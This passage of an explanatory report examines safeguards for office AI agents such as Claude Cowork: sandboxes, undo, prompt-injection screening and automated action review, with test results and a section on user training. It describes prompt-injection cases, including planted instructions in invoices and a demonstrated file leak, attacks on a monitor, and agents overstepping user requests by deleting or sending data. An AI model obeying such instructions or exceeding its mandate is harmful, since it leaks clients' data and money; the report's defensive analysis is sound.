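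No spreadsheet vendor has fixed this with a default setting. Excel can flag a formula that differs from those around it, but it can't determine whether the owner meant to leave last month's refunds out of the total.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

The defaults that worked relied on something the software could check without knowing what the user was trying to do:

| Technology | What the software can check | Can the vendor settle the question in advance? |
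|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messaging | Nothing to check, since it encrypts every message | Yes |
| Browser warnings about malicious sites | Whether the site is on a list of dangerous ones | Mostly |
| Macro block | Whether the file came from the internet | Mostly, but it also stops useful macros |
| Two-step login | Whether someone holding the user's phone approves | Mostly, unless she approves a thief's request |
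| Spreadsheets | Whether a formula looks unusual | No, it depends on what the author meant |
| An agent sending a file | The recipient, the file and the agent's permissions | Rarely, it depends on the task and the file's contents |

In 1999, Whitten and Tygar thought automation might secure a communications channel, but not set file access for a user who wants to share some files and not others. Only the user knows what she wants to share, so it is hard for software to check her settings for mistakes.

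Whether an agent's action is appropriate also depends, in nearly every case, on what the user asked for. Deleting duplicate entries is appropriate if a bookkeeper asked for a clean-up, but overreach if she only asked the agent to add new entries. A default that blocked every deletion and outgoing email would prevent a lot of harm, but it would also stop the agent from doing much of what Anthropic sells it to do.

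Fixed defaults can still limit the damage when they don't depend on anyone's intentions. Dropbox kept old versions of the law professor's lecture notes whether or not he wanted Claude to delete them. A vendor could likewise make every deletion by an agent reversible for a month, though that wouldn't help with sent emails or leaked records.

Unlike macro blocking and other safeguards for earlier technologies, automated review of agents can also judge whether an action fits the user's request, such as whether she wanted a lounge pass. In Yan's simulated day, the review referred every overreaching action to the user but only three of the eleven necessary ones.

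Hossain and colleagues tested how much knowing the user's wishes matters. They built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and compares a proposed action with the restriction the user set, such as "summary totals only". They tested it with two small models as agents. Without the monitor, the first agent carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs in which an attacker tried to misdirect it. When the monitor could block actions, this fell to 6, and the agent still completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104.

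The monitor did much worse without the user's restriction to compare against. It caught 37.5% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86.2%, and its false alarm rate rose from about 4% to 12.5%. Incomplete records also reduced the share it caught, to 63.8%. These were scripted tests, and the monitor worked from recorded data without using a language model to judge each check. A language model that can interpret ordinary instructions could probably apply the same idea to a much wider range of office tasks, but the study didn't test that.

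A check by a reviewing model needs the user to say what she doesn't want. If the bookkeeper writes "send the auditor whatever she needs", the model has to infer whether that includes the full invoices, and an experienced colleague would probably judge this better. A model's judgement is also easier to attack than a fixed rule. The macro block applied whatever a document said, so attackers had to find a way around it. If the reviewing model reads the invoice, an attacker can add a line claiming that the auditor has already asked for everything.

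## Which protections can vendors build in?

Cowork now comes with several precautions that programmers used to set up for themselves, but each of them leaves some kinds of harm untouched.

| Protection | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with chosen folders | Damage to other files, programs and machines | Damage inside those folders, or through connectors and the user's own screen |
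| Confirmation before deletion | Permanent deletions the user didn't want, if she reads the prompt | Overwritten files, wrong entries, sent messages |
| Screening of incoming content | Many hidden instructions | Fraud that looks like ordinary business, and the agent's own mistakes |
| Automated review | Many clearly dangerous actions | Harm that depends on what the user meant or on facts the reviewing model can't see |
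| Outright bans | Certain actions, even if the user asks for them | A banned action that the reviewing model fails to recognise |
| Undo | Lost or altered files | Sent email, payments and leaked data |

### Sandboxes, deletion prompts and undo

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes the current sandbox, which gives each session a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers. This environment can't reach the user's home or company network and disappears when the session ends. The agent can reach the user's computer only through Claude's desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. If the user has connected the invoices folder but not the payroll folder next to it, a faulty script can ruin only the invoices.

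A firm that restricts the sandbox's internet access may not realize that the restrictions don't apply to connectors, web search or the tool that fetches web pages. When the agent operates the user's own screen, there is no sandbox. The agent asks before using each application, but a link it clicks in an approved application can open one the user never approved.

Cowork asks before permanently deleting files in every mode, even the one that skips all other approvals. The prompt is sensible because most office tasks involve few permanent deletions, so users are less likely to tire of being asked. But it covers only deletion, and an agent can destroy last year's ledger by replacing its contents with an empty table. Users can also approve the wrong deletion, such as that of the old timesheet in Yan's experiment.

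Undo helps with overwritten files too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested YoloFS, a system that shows an agent what each command changed and lets it reverse the changes. They used 102 coding tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without protection. The agent reversed nothing in 36 of the tasks, and 33 of those ended in harm. YoloFS normally has a person review the changes as well, which would probably have caught more of the harm.

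YoloFS didn't reduce harm on a broader set of 682 coding tasks, because nobody can take back a password once an agent has sent it out. Harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with YoloFS and 19.7% with no protection. That small difference means little, because the protected and unprotected agents ran in different software.

### Screening what the agent reads

Anthropic also tries to catch hidden instructions before the agent acts on them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, describes a detector that scans files, web pages and other material before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attempt to take control, the detector adds a warning telling the agent to distrust it and return to what the user asked for. The suspicious text stays in place, so the agent's model still reads it and must avoid following it.

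Office mail makes this difficult because much of it is legitimate instructions from outsiders. "Please send the signed copy to our new address" is usually a genuine request. A forged letter announcing a supplier's new bank details may contain nothing addressed to an AI, so a detector could correctly find no hidden instruction and the firm could still pay a thief.

### How automated review reaches a decision

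Anthropic calls its automated review auto mode. In Claude Code, it works in these steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions that the user's narrow allow rules permit. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as one that lets any Python program run.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control.
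3. Commands, web requests, connector actions and changes to files elsewhere go to a second model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of what the agent has read.
4. This reviewing model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it sees no problem, the action runs.
5. If the quick check would block the action, the model examines the same material again and reasons through it. It considers more than twenty default rules, any exceptions, and whether the user authorised the action.
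6. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and has to look for a safer approach. After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without a user present, it stops.

The reviewing model is shown so little because an agent can produce a persuasive excuse for a bad action, and a malicious invoice can contain instructions for any model that reads it. Suppose hidden text in a PDF leads the bookkeeper's agent to try to send three months of invoices to an unfamiliar address. The reviewing model can detect that she never asked for this without seeing the hidden text.

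But the reviewing model may also lack the facts it needs to approve a legitimate email. If Harris Ltd asks for a copy of its statement at a new address, the reviewing model can't tell whether the agent took the address from Harris's message or made it up. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback and accepts it in return for better protection from prompt injection. In Anthropic's own tests, the reviewing model was also worse at spotting overreach when it saw everything than when it saw the shorter record.

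By August, Anthropic had added bans on some actions that the reviewing model should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take a banned action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, and organisations can add their own bans. The bans still depend on a model recognising the action. In Anthropic's March test of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, auto mode missed 5.7%. A connector with no permission to send data can't be used to send it, even if the model misses the attempt.

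### What Anthropic's tests found

For its March results, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full process. Anthropic also tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of these, compared with 17% for the full process.

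The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more than twice as many overreaching actions through. If these rates held for a bookkeeping job with 200 reviewed actions, the quick check alone would produce about 17 false alarms and the full process about one. Few people would put up with 17, but a firm that handles clients' money might accept more than one to catch more overreaching actions.

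With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Someone had to refuse or flag each action for it to enter the test, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A non-technical request such as "Sort out the Harris account" would be at least as easy to misunderstand. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions, but found no fix that helped enough to justify the problems it caused elsewhere.

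Anthropic published a second set of results in August, alongside the study in which auto mode caught 89% of planted commands and paid testers caught 13.6%. For this second set, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

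Those figures include attacks that Apollo had shown Anthropic. On attacks that Apollo withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points.

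Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took at least one seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen auto mode for different work. If the safety system also flagged auto mode sessions for trivial problems more often, that alone would make the share with serious harm look lower.

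### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well agents resist prompt injection. The company tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and a successful attack would have led to something like stolen data or financial fraud. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, and none succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with Auto-review, in 42 attempts (5.83%).

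But very little of Claude's advantage came from auto mode. In bypass mode, where nothing reviewed the models' actions, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models. Without review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test is good evidence that these Claude models resist this kind of attack, but it can't show how well auto mode would protect a model that doesn't.

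Zero successes in 720 attempts does not mean that the risk is zero. If all the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. If each scenario always turned out the same way, the ten repeats would add no information and the limit would be about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, but a determined attacker would tune them against the current one. It used its own browser connection, which left out safeguards in both companies' browser products, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

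Anthropic's Cat Wu had said in the summer that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Less than three weeks after the results came out, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* puts the rate at 60–80%, based on sets of about five runs, so it is very uncertain. Willison added a correction that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model didn't follow planted instructions, so it doesn't directly contradict the Trajectory Labs result.

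Rehberger and Willison both concluded that an agent exposed to attackers needs a sandbox with restricted internet access. Willison had already written in March that he trusted fixed limits on file and network access far more than a model's review.

### Why another test found 81% misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in the spring and reported a far higher miss rate. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for work on servers and software releases. In each request, the user's aim is clear but something else is vague, such as which items the request covers or how far the effects could spread. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

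Most of the difference from Anthropic's 17% probably comes from the requests. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous ones, and judging consent was already auto mode's main weakness in Anthropic's own data. They describe the two figures as results for different workloads, not as a contradiction.

The exemption for project files explains some of the rest, because it kept 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) from reaching the reviewing model. When an agent lacked the usual command, it often got the same effect by editing a file, and the overall miss rate for clean-up tasks rose to 92.9%. But even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the model missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

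These tests predate Anthropic's improvements over the summer, so the rates may be lower now. Both the 17% and the 81% count only actions that had already gone too far, so neither is the chance that an ordinary office task goes wrong. Still, office requests are often vague in the way Ji and colleagues describe. "Tidy up the supplier list" doesn't specify whether the agent should merge duplicates or delete them, or whether it can remove a supplier the firm hasn't used since 2023.

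Clearly stating the scope of a task seems to help a lot. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code on matched pairs of harmless tasks. The agent never overreached when the request stated what it could touch, but did so in 17.1% of cases without that statement. (Anthropic's 17% is a separate figure that measures the reviewing model's misses.) A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), suggests that the agent was responding to the explicit sentence and hadn't worked out the limits from the task. If so, a vendor could have the agent ask about scope before it starts.

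### Reviewing what an action does

Wu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from auto mode than Anthropic did. Of their 682 coding tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode, 44.0% against 57.4%. However, they tested Anthropic's software and rules with other companies' models as both the agent and the reviewer. The agent without approval also ran in different software, so the comparison is rough.

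A reviewing model that sees only a request to run a month-end script can't tell whether the script adds up the invoices or deletes them. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated environment and holds back the result. The reviewing model then reads a short report of what the command did, and Caper either keeps the changes or restores the earlier state.

In a test in Claude Code, Caper replaced auto mode's reviewing model while the other models stayed the same. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broad set of tasks, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on those where a tool concealed the harm. In its standard set-up, Caper blocked only 1.0% of matched tasks in which the tool was harmless. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about as long as the same reviewing model took without a report.

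Wu and colleagues were testing their own invention, and none of their attackers tried to detect the trial run or delay the damage. But the idea would suit a ledger well. An agent could enter all 60 invoices in a copy, and the bookkeeper or a reviewing model could look at the changes before they reached the real accounts. The bookkeeper would be checking invoices, which she understands, rather than commands. It wouldn't work for email, because a message sent to a supplier can't be taken back.

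### The Cowork demonstration

Two days after Cowork launched in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that Cowork could leak confidential files. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connected a folder of property documents and uploaded a file containing hidden instructions. Cowork then sent a loan estimate, including partial social security numbers, to the attacker without asking for approval. The sandbox was working and blocked nearly all outside connections, but the data left through a service it allowed.

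PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for the main demonstration. Opus 4.5, which resists such attacks better, also leaked customer records in a separate test. PromptArmor didn't report how often the attack failed, so the tests show only that a leak was possible. PromptArmor also said that Anthropic had acknowledged the weakness in an earlier product but hadn't fixed it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* dates the discovery of that weakness to October 2025.

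When Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, its advice to users included monitoring Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, objected that it was unfair to ask this of "regular non-programmer users". But he credited Anthropic with turning on a sandbox by default, which he admitted was more than he usually did for himself.

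His objection looks even stronger now that Li and colleagues have found that people rarely notice a compromised agent. The PromptArmor user would have had to open the details of a running command, understand it and stop it before the upload finished. Even an attentive bookkeeper who knew every property in the folder would have had little chance of doing this in time.

Since then, Anthropic has moved Cowork's sandbox to its own servers and let auto mode check the agent's actions. The safety guidance tells users that they shouldn't expect to check every command. It suggests plainer warning signs, such as the agent opening files they never mentioned or doing more than they asked. But it still includes the advice about "suspicious actions" and doesn't say whether Anthropic closed the gap that PromptArmor used.

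### Results for coding, customers in accounts

Anthropic says the data it published in August are specific to Claude Code. It gives no false alarm or miss rates for office tasks, although it says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. The closest evidence from everyday tasks comes from Yan's simulated day, in which a different reviewing model succeeded, but that was a scripted test with fairly clear goals and no attacker.

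Office work may be harder to protect. Claude Code's exemption for project files relies on version control, which a folder of spreadsheets may lack. Anthropic says auto mode reviews "each action" in Cowork, so it may not make the same exception there. Claude Code also trusts only the current project by default. In an accounts inbox, nearly every useful message goes to someone outside the firm, so an outside recipient is a much weaker sign of danger.

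Many office actions, however, are easier to understand than commands, which can conceal a program. A connector's request to send a file names the file and the recipient. A vendor could also check accounting facts, such as whether a supplier's bank details have changed since the last payment. This would catch some fraud that a prompt-injection detector and a general reviewing model would both miss.

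Anthropic's precautions would rule out some of the work it advertises. It advises users not to give Cowork access to sensitive local files, "like financial documents". It also warns against scheduling tasks that open sensitive files or send messages, but one of the scheduled tasks it suggests, chasing overdue invoices, could easily require both.

### Which protections are on by default?

Last year, Claude Code asked before editing files or running commands, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). Anthropic introduced auto mode, which uses automated review, as an optional preview on 24 March, and all Claude Code users could choose it by 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It became the default for individual and Team plans on 14 August, according to Hall's *PSA* (2026). Later versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).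 A project's own settings can't turn on auto mode or bypass mode, so downloading a stranger's project doesn't weaken a user's protection in this way.

The change reached office workers later. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it reached their organisations. Anthropic calls auto mode "Automatically approve" in these apps. It also offers "Manually approve" and "Skip all approvals", which is another name for bypass mode.

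OpenAI relies more on the sandbox. As Wu and colleagues describe it, Codex works by default in a sandbox with no internet access, and Auto-review examines only requests to leave the workspace. This protects strongly against leaks if the agent has no other way to send data out. But the agent could ruin every file in the workspace without triggering a review, so the user needs a copy or backup. ChatGPT Work also relies on users to approve key actions.

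In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, Microsoft's and Google's tools for programmers, VS Code Copilot and Gemini CLI, left the sandbox off by default. This is the clearest evidence on the two companies, but it doesn't show how Microsoft Copilot or Gemini for business will treat an accounts team's mail, because those products work mainly through the companies' own online services.

Defaults seem to affect how far agents go beyond their task. *Overeager Coding Agents* compared four products in about 7,500 runs of harmless tasks. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overreached substantially more often than OpenHands, which pauses to ask whether it should continue. The products differ in other ways too, so pausing may not explain the whole gap. Pausing does give users a chance to stop the agent, but it would help less in practice if they always said yes.

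### The commercial case for fewer prompts

Vendors gain from interrupting their users less. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, though people with a lot of work for an agent may be more likely to choose auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article for customers, describes human oversight as "the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours. Agents that run for hours also use more of Anthropic's paid service.

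The numbers may still be right. Anthropic published the 17% miss rate and called it "the honest number". It stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that auto mode needs, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A serious leak would also hurt its business.

Commercial interest is more likely to affect which comparisons a vendor makes. In March, Anthropic presented auto mode as a replacement for bypass mode and wrote that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. Five months later, auto mode became the default for both kinds of user. Anthropic's August article compares auto mode with people reading commands, but not with people reading plain-language requests like those in Yan's experiment, where catch rates were much higher.

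At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode works. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block. The 10% figure therefore can't show that Gusto's sessions contained real dangers, though they may well have.

The two kinds of error also harm different people. A false alarm annoys the user and makes the product less attractive, which quickly hurts the vendor. A missed action harms the customer first, and according to Anthropic's guidance, users remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages and payments.

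That guidance recommends switching to "Manually approve" for tasks that involve sensitive files or where mistakes would be hard to undo, such as sending messages or making purchases. Most of the bookkeeper's invoice task fits that description. Anthropic's October announcement doesn't explain how the new default fits with the company's promise that small-business users will approve every message, post and payment. If the promise still holds in auto mode, she keeps the most important prompts and avoids many of the others. If it doesn't, she has to know to change the setting before the agent first replies to a supplier.

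## What can training achieve?

A course on agents could change what people know, what they do when a permission prompt appears, or which tasks and data they give an agent. A bookkeeper might learn that an invoice can contain hidden instructions and still approve a strange email when prompted at month-end. Or she might forget that lesson but still give the agent a copy of the ledger rather than the original. Experiments show that courses can raise knowledge, at least for a few months. The evidence on how people respond in the moment comes mostly from phishing research and is discouraging. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether courses help people choose tasks and data well, although this may be the most useful thing to teach.

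### The hospital trial

Phishing emails trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. Employers have tested anti-phishing training on tens of thousands of staff, so it is the best-measured comparison for training people to use agents safely.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, including doctors, nurses, and finance and administrative staff. The organisation randomly divided them into five groups and sent each person a fake phishing email about once a month. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a lesson. The lesson was either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

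On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of people clicked on a fake request to reset their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on a fake notice about a change to the vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation email (31.0% of the control group and 30.8% of the trained groups). By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

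One reason for the small effect is that few people paid attention to a lesson. Only people who clicked got one, more than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and people completed just 24% of them. The 1.7 points are therefore an average that includes many employees who never saw any training. The effect on those who did may be several times larger, but an employer who buys this kind of programme gets the average effect across all its employees.

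People who completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who got one but didn't finish. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues point out that if carefulness explained the whole difference, people who finished a page of tips should have shown a similar benefit, and they didn't. That argument is reasonable, but an interactive exercise takes more effort, so finishing one may be a stronger sign of carefulness.

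Staff also had to take a security course every year, and those who had taken it recently clicked as often as those who had taken it long ago. That result compares recent training with old training, so it can't rule out a benefit that lasts for years. But such a benefit seems unlikely, because in earlier studies people's gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four to five months, and in one case after a month.

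Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably get more from technical protection than from training. A password manager, for example, fills in a password only on the correct website, however convincing a fake one looks.

### Studies with better and worse results

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result. An organisation sent its about 1,300 employees more than 13,000 fake phishing emails and gave immediate feedback. Their susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months, and about 70% of those who fell for one email didn't repeat the mistake.

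However, the 52% is a fall over time, which can also happen if later emails are less convincing. The researchers assigned employees to groups at random and adjusted for the month, which they say reduced such problems without eliminating them. The 70% is also less impressive than it sounds, because about 54% of all the people who clicked once in the hospital trial, trained or not, didn't click again during the study.

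Training may do more to get people to report attacks. In a randomised trial with about 4,000 employees of a US financial technology company, interactive training increased reporting by 37% compared with the control group (Rozema and Davis, 2025, *Does Phishing Training Work?*). The result comes from a conference poster, so it deserves some caution. But reporting is valuable even if few people do it, since one employee can warn the others.

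Other trials found that training did little or even backfired. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied about 14,000 employees over 15 months and offered half of them a training page when they fell for a fake email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) found that training could leave employees overconfident. The training reduced clicks slightly, but Ho and colleagues note that emails warning of the consequences of failing worked just as well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists, which a firm can do without a course.

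### Why agents may be harder

A person who receives a phishing email can look at the sender's address and decide whether to click. If she has delegated her inbox to an agent, the agent reads the email, and any instructions hidden in it may never appear on her screen. She is waiting for the agent to finish the invoices and has no particular reason to look for an attack.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who use agents have to do their own work while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe. They apply to agents an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets at the skills she needs when it fails. A bookkeeper who enters invoices by hand learns roughly what a supplier charges each month. After a year of leaving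 this to an agent, she might not notice a bill for twice as much.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI and found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. Telling people to stay alert won't help much if they already think they are alert.

Sometimes even an alert user has no chance to step in. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies ways that people's dealings with agents go wrong, includes cases where the user regains control only after the agent has done something consequential. In another of its examples, the agent of Lovable, whose product builds apps from descriptions, wrote an access check that "allows the people it should block". Nobody noticed, and the fault ended up in more than 170 apps.

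In one way, though, supervising an agent should be easier than spotting phishing, because the bookkeeper knows what she asked the agent to do, while a stranger's email could be about almost anything. If the agent proposes to send old invoices to an address she doesn't know, she can refuse because she never asked for that.

### What studies of AI training have measured

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether training people to use or oversee agents reduces harmful actions.

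In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played a language model being trained. They then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 among 133 people who hadn't done the exercise. The study was about resisting persuasion, and self-rated knowledge doesn't show what people would let an agent do when they are busy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk et al. (2026) taught people to notice when a chatbot was merely agreeing with them, but measured how accurately they then ranked items in survival scenarios.

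*TrainShield* (2026) describes a program that shows users a short security lesson when it detects a risky event, which brings training closer to the moment of decision. Volunteers tried it for about two weeks and then filled in a questionnaire, which recorded what they thought of the lessons but not whether they behaved more safely. Similarly, people promised to be more careful after Li and colleagues' simulated attacks, but those promises don't show whether their behavior changed.

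Experience with chatbots may not carry over to agents. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) recruited 20 computer science students to use OpenClaw. All had used ChatGPT, but the paper classed them as new to delegation because they had little experience of deciding what an AI system may send, change or run. A firm whose staff have used ChatGPT for two years could easily overlook the difference between using a chatbot and delegating to an agent.

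Knowing the job doesn't fully protect people from an AI system's mistakes either. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. In one version of the test, participants saw the AI's answer with no explanation. When that answer was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the others about 76%. Both groups did better on these questions when they saw no AI suggestion.

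### What users learn now

Dartmouth College's guidance for Cowork users is a good example of what organisations teach. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, from August 2026, repeats Anthropic's advice about protecting sensitive files, approving risky actions manually and watching for overreach. It also recommends that users:

- connect only the folders a task needs
- let the agent browse only trusted sites
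- start with low-risk scheduled tasks, and review the results after each run
- use verified add-ons, and check what access they request.

The advice on folders, sites and add-ons needs attention mainly at the start, so busy staff are more likely to follow it than the advice to keep watching the agent. But an accounts team would need more specific advice about financial records, such as which ledger to copy and which months to leave out.

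By February 2026, Syracuse University had switched off Claude Cowork for everyone rather than rely on training, according to its document *Claude Cowork*. Its main reason was a lack of central records, but it also worried that people might not understand how much access they were granting. Cowork was still a preview then, so the university may have changed its mind since.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) combines teaching with software. It offers seven steps meant to require no security expertise and an add-on that automates important security settings. Some of the steps also use other software, such as a scanner for add-ons.

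| Step | What software can take over | What the user still has to do or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's rights | An ordinary user account stops the agent from changing system files | Set up the account, and recheck the settings after every update |
| Vet add-ons | A scanner looks for common signs of malicious behaviour | Whether an add-on wants access it doesn't need, makes exaggerated claims or comes from an unknown developer |
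| Isolate web content | A sandbox restricts what instructions in a web page can do | Whether she asked for the action the agent proposes after reading a page or message |
| Back up and confirm | Cloud storage keeps old versions, and OpenClaw asks before risky actions | What to back up, and whether the action matches her request |
| Protect keys (passwords that let a program use a service) | OpenClaw's settings hold the key, so the chat doesn't need it | Never paste a key into the chat, and replace keys every few months |
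| Cap spending | A prepaid service stops when the credit runs out | Choose a budget, and stop tasks that take suspiciously long |
| Update carefully | A repair command finds and fixes faulty settings | Whether an update is an urgent security fix or can wait a few days |

Only the spending cap works almost entirely on its own. Some of the other steps are also harder than they look. To store certain keys, for instance, users have to edit "environment variables", which few bookkeepers will have heard of.

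The scanner can give false reassurance. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that compared three scanners on 67,453 add-ons submitted to OpenClaw's official store. Of the add-ons flagged by at least one scanner, more than 80% were flagged by only one. An add-on that passes a single scanner could therefore still be malicious, and the user has to decide whether its developer seems trustworthy.

To guard against prompt injection, the guide recommends treating any action that follows a web page or message as suspicious unless the user explicitly asked for it. This is a good rule for someone researching a holiday. It is less useful to a bookkeeper who has asked an agent to answer suppliers, because almost every action in an accounts inbox follows a message. The rule would help her refuse a bulk export of invoices, but it wouldn't help her decide whether a particular reply is safe.

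Zheng and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether people follow the steps and whether the steps make them safer.

### A course, supervised practice or a trained colleague?

A single course is cheap and can reach everyone, but people forget what they learned, and the products change. Staff who learned in September 2026 how Cowork asks for approval might have needed a new lesson by November because Anthropic had changed the default.

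With supervised practice, a new user would do her first few tasks with someone who reviews what the agent did, giving her feedback she wouldn't get by herself. A phishing exercise can correct people because the employer planted the email and knows who clicked. But when a bookkeeper approves a harmful action by an agent, often nothing visible happens, so she may conclude that approving is safe. This could partly explain why experienced Claude Code users let it run without approvals more often than beginners do.

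Ho and colleagues say that live, individual teaching might work much better than current phishing training but would have to be affordable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise signs of fatigue, rotating the job of overseer, and having staff keep practising the underlying work. These are proposals based on research into other kinds of automation.

A trained colleague in each team could do the work that needs technical knowledge, such as setting up a limited account, and answer questions when an agent does something odd. The others would then have much less to learn. The evidence for this is indirect. In the Gmail encryption study, the only pair that succeeded included someone who already understood the method. The increase in reporting that Rozema and Davis found would also be more useful if reports went to someone who could act on them.

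But the colleague can't help with problems nobody brings to her, and at the 15-person heating company she probably has another full-time job. The most sensible arrangement may be a short course on the basics, a few supervised tasks drawn from the team's own work, and a colleague who handles the set-up.

### The legal duty in the EU

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work, to ensure that their staff had what the European Commission called "a sufficient level of AI literacy". This means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks.

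The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this duty, partly because of the burden on smaller firms. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf. They must consider people's knowledge and experience, the setting, and who might be affected, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to the law firm Cooley, the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

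The duty applies to firms of every size, including those that only use a chatbot. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that firms don't need a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. It recommends keeping records of training, offering refreshers, and adding material for particular roles. It warns that a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of a firm's duty of care, especially if someone suffers harm.

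So an accounting firm in Munich has to do something about AI literacy, but it could probably comply without checking whether its staff supervise agents any better. The amended law also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. Examples about connectors and permission prompts would be more useful to that firm than another general introduction to AI.

### What seems worth teaching

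| Skill | Basis | Why |
|---|---|---|
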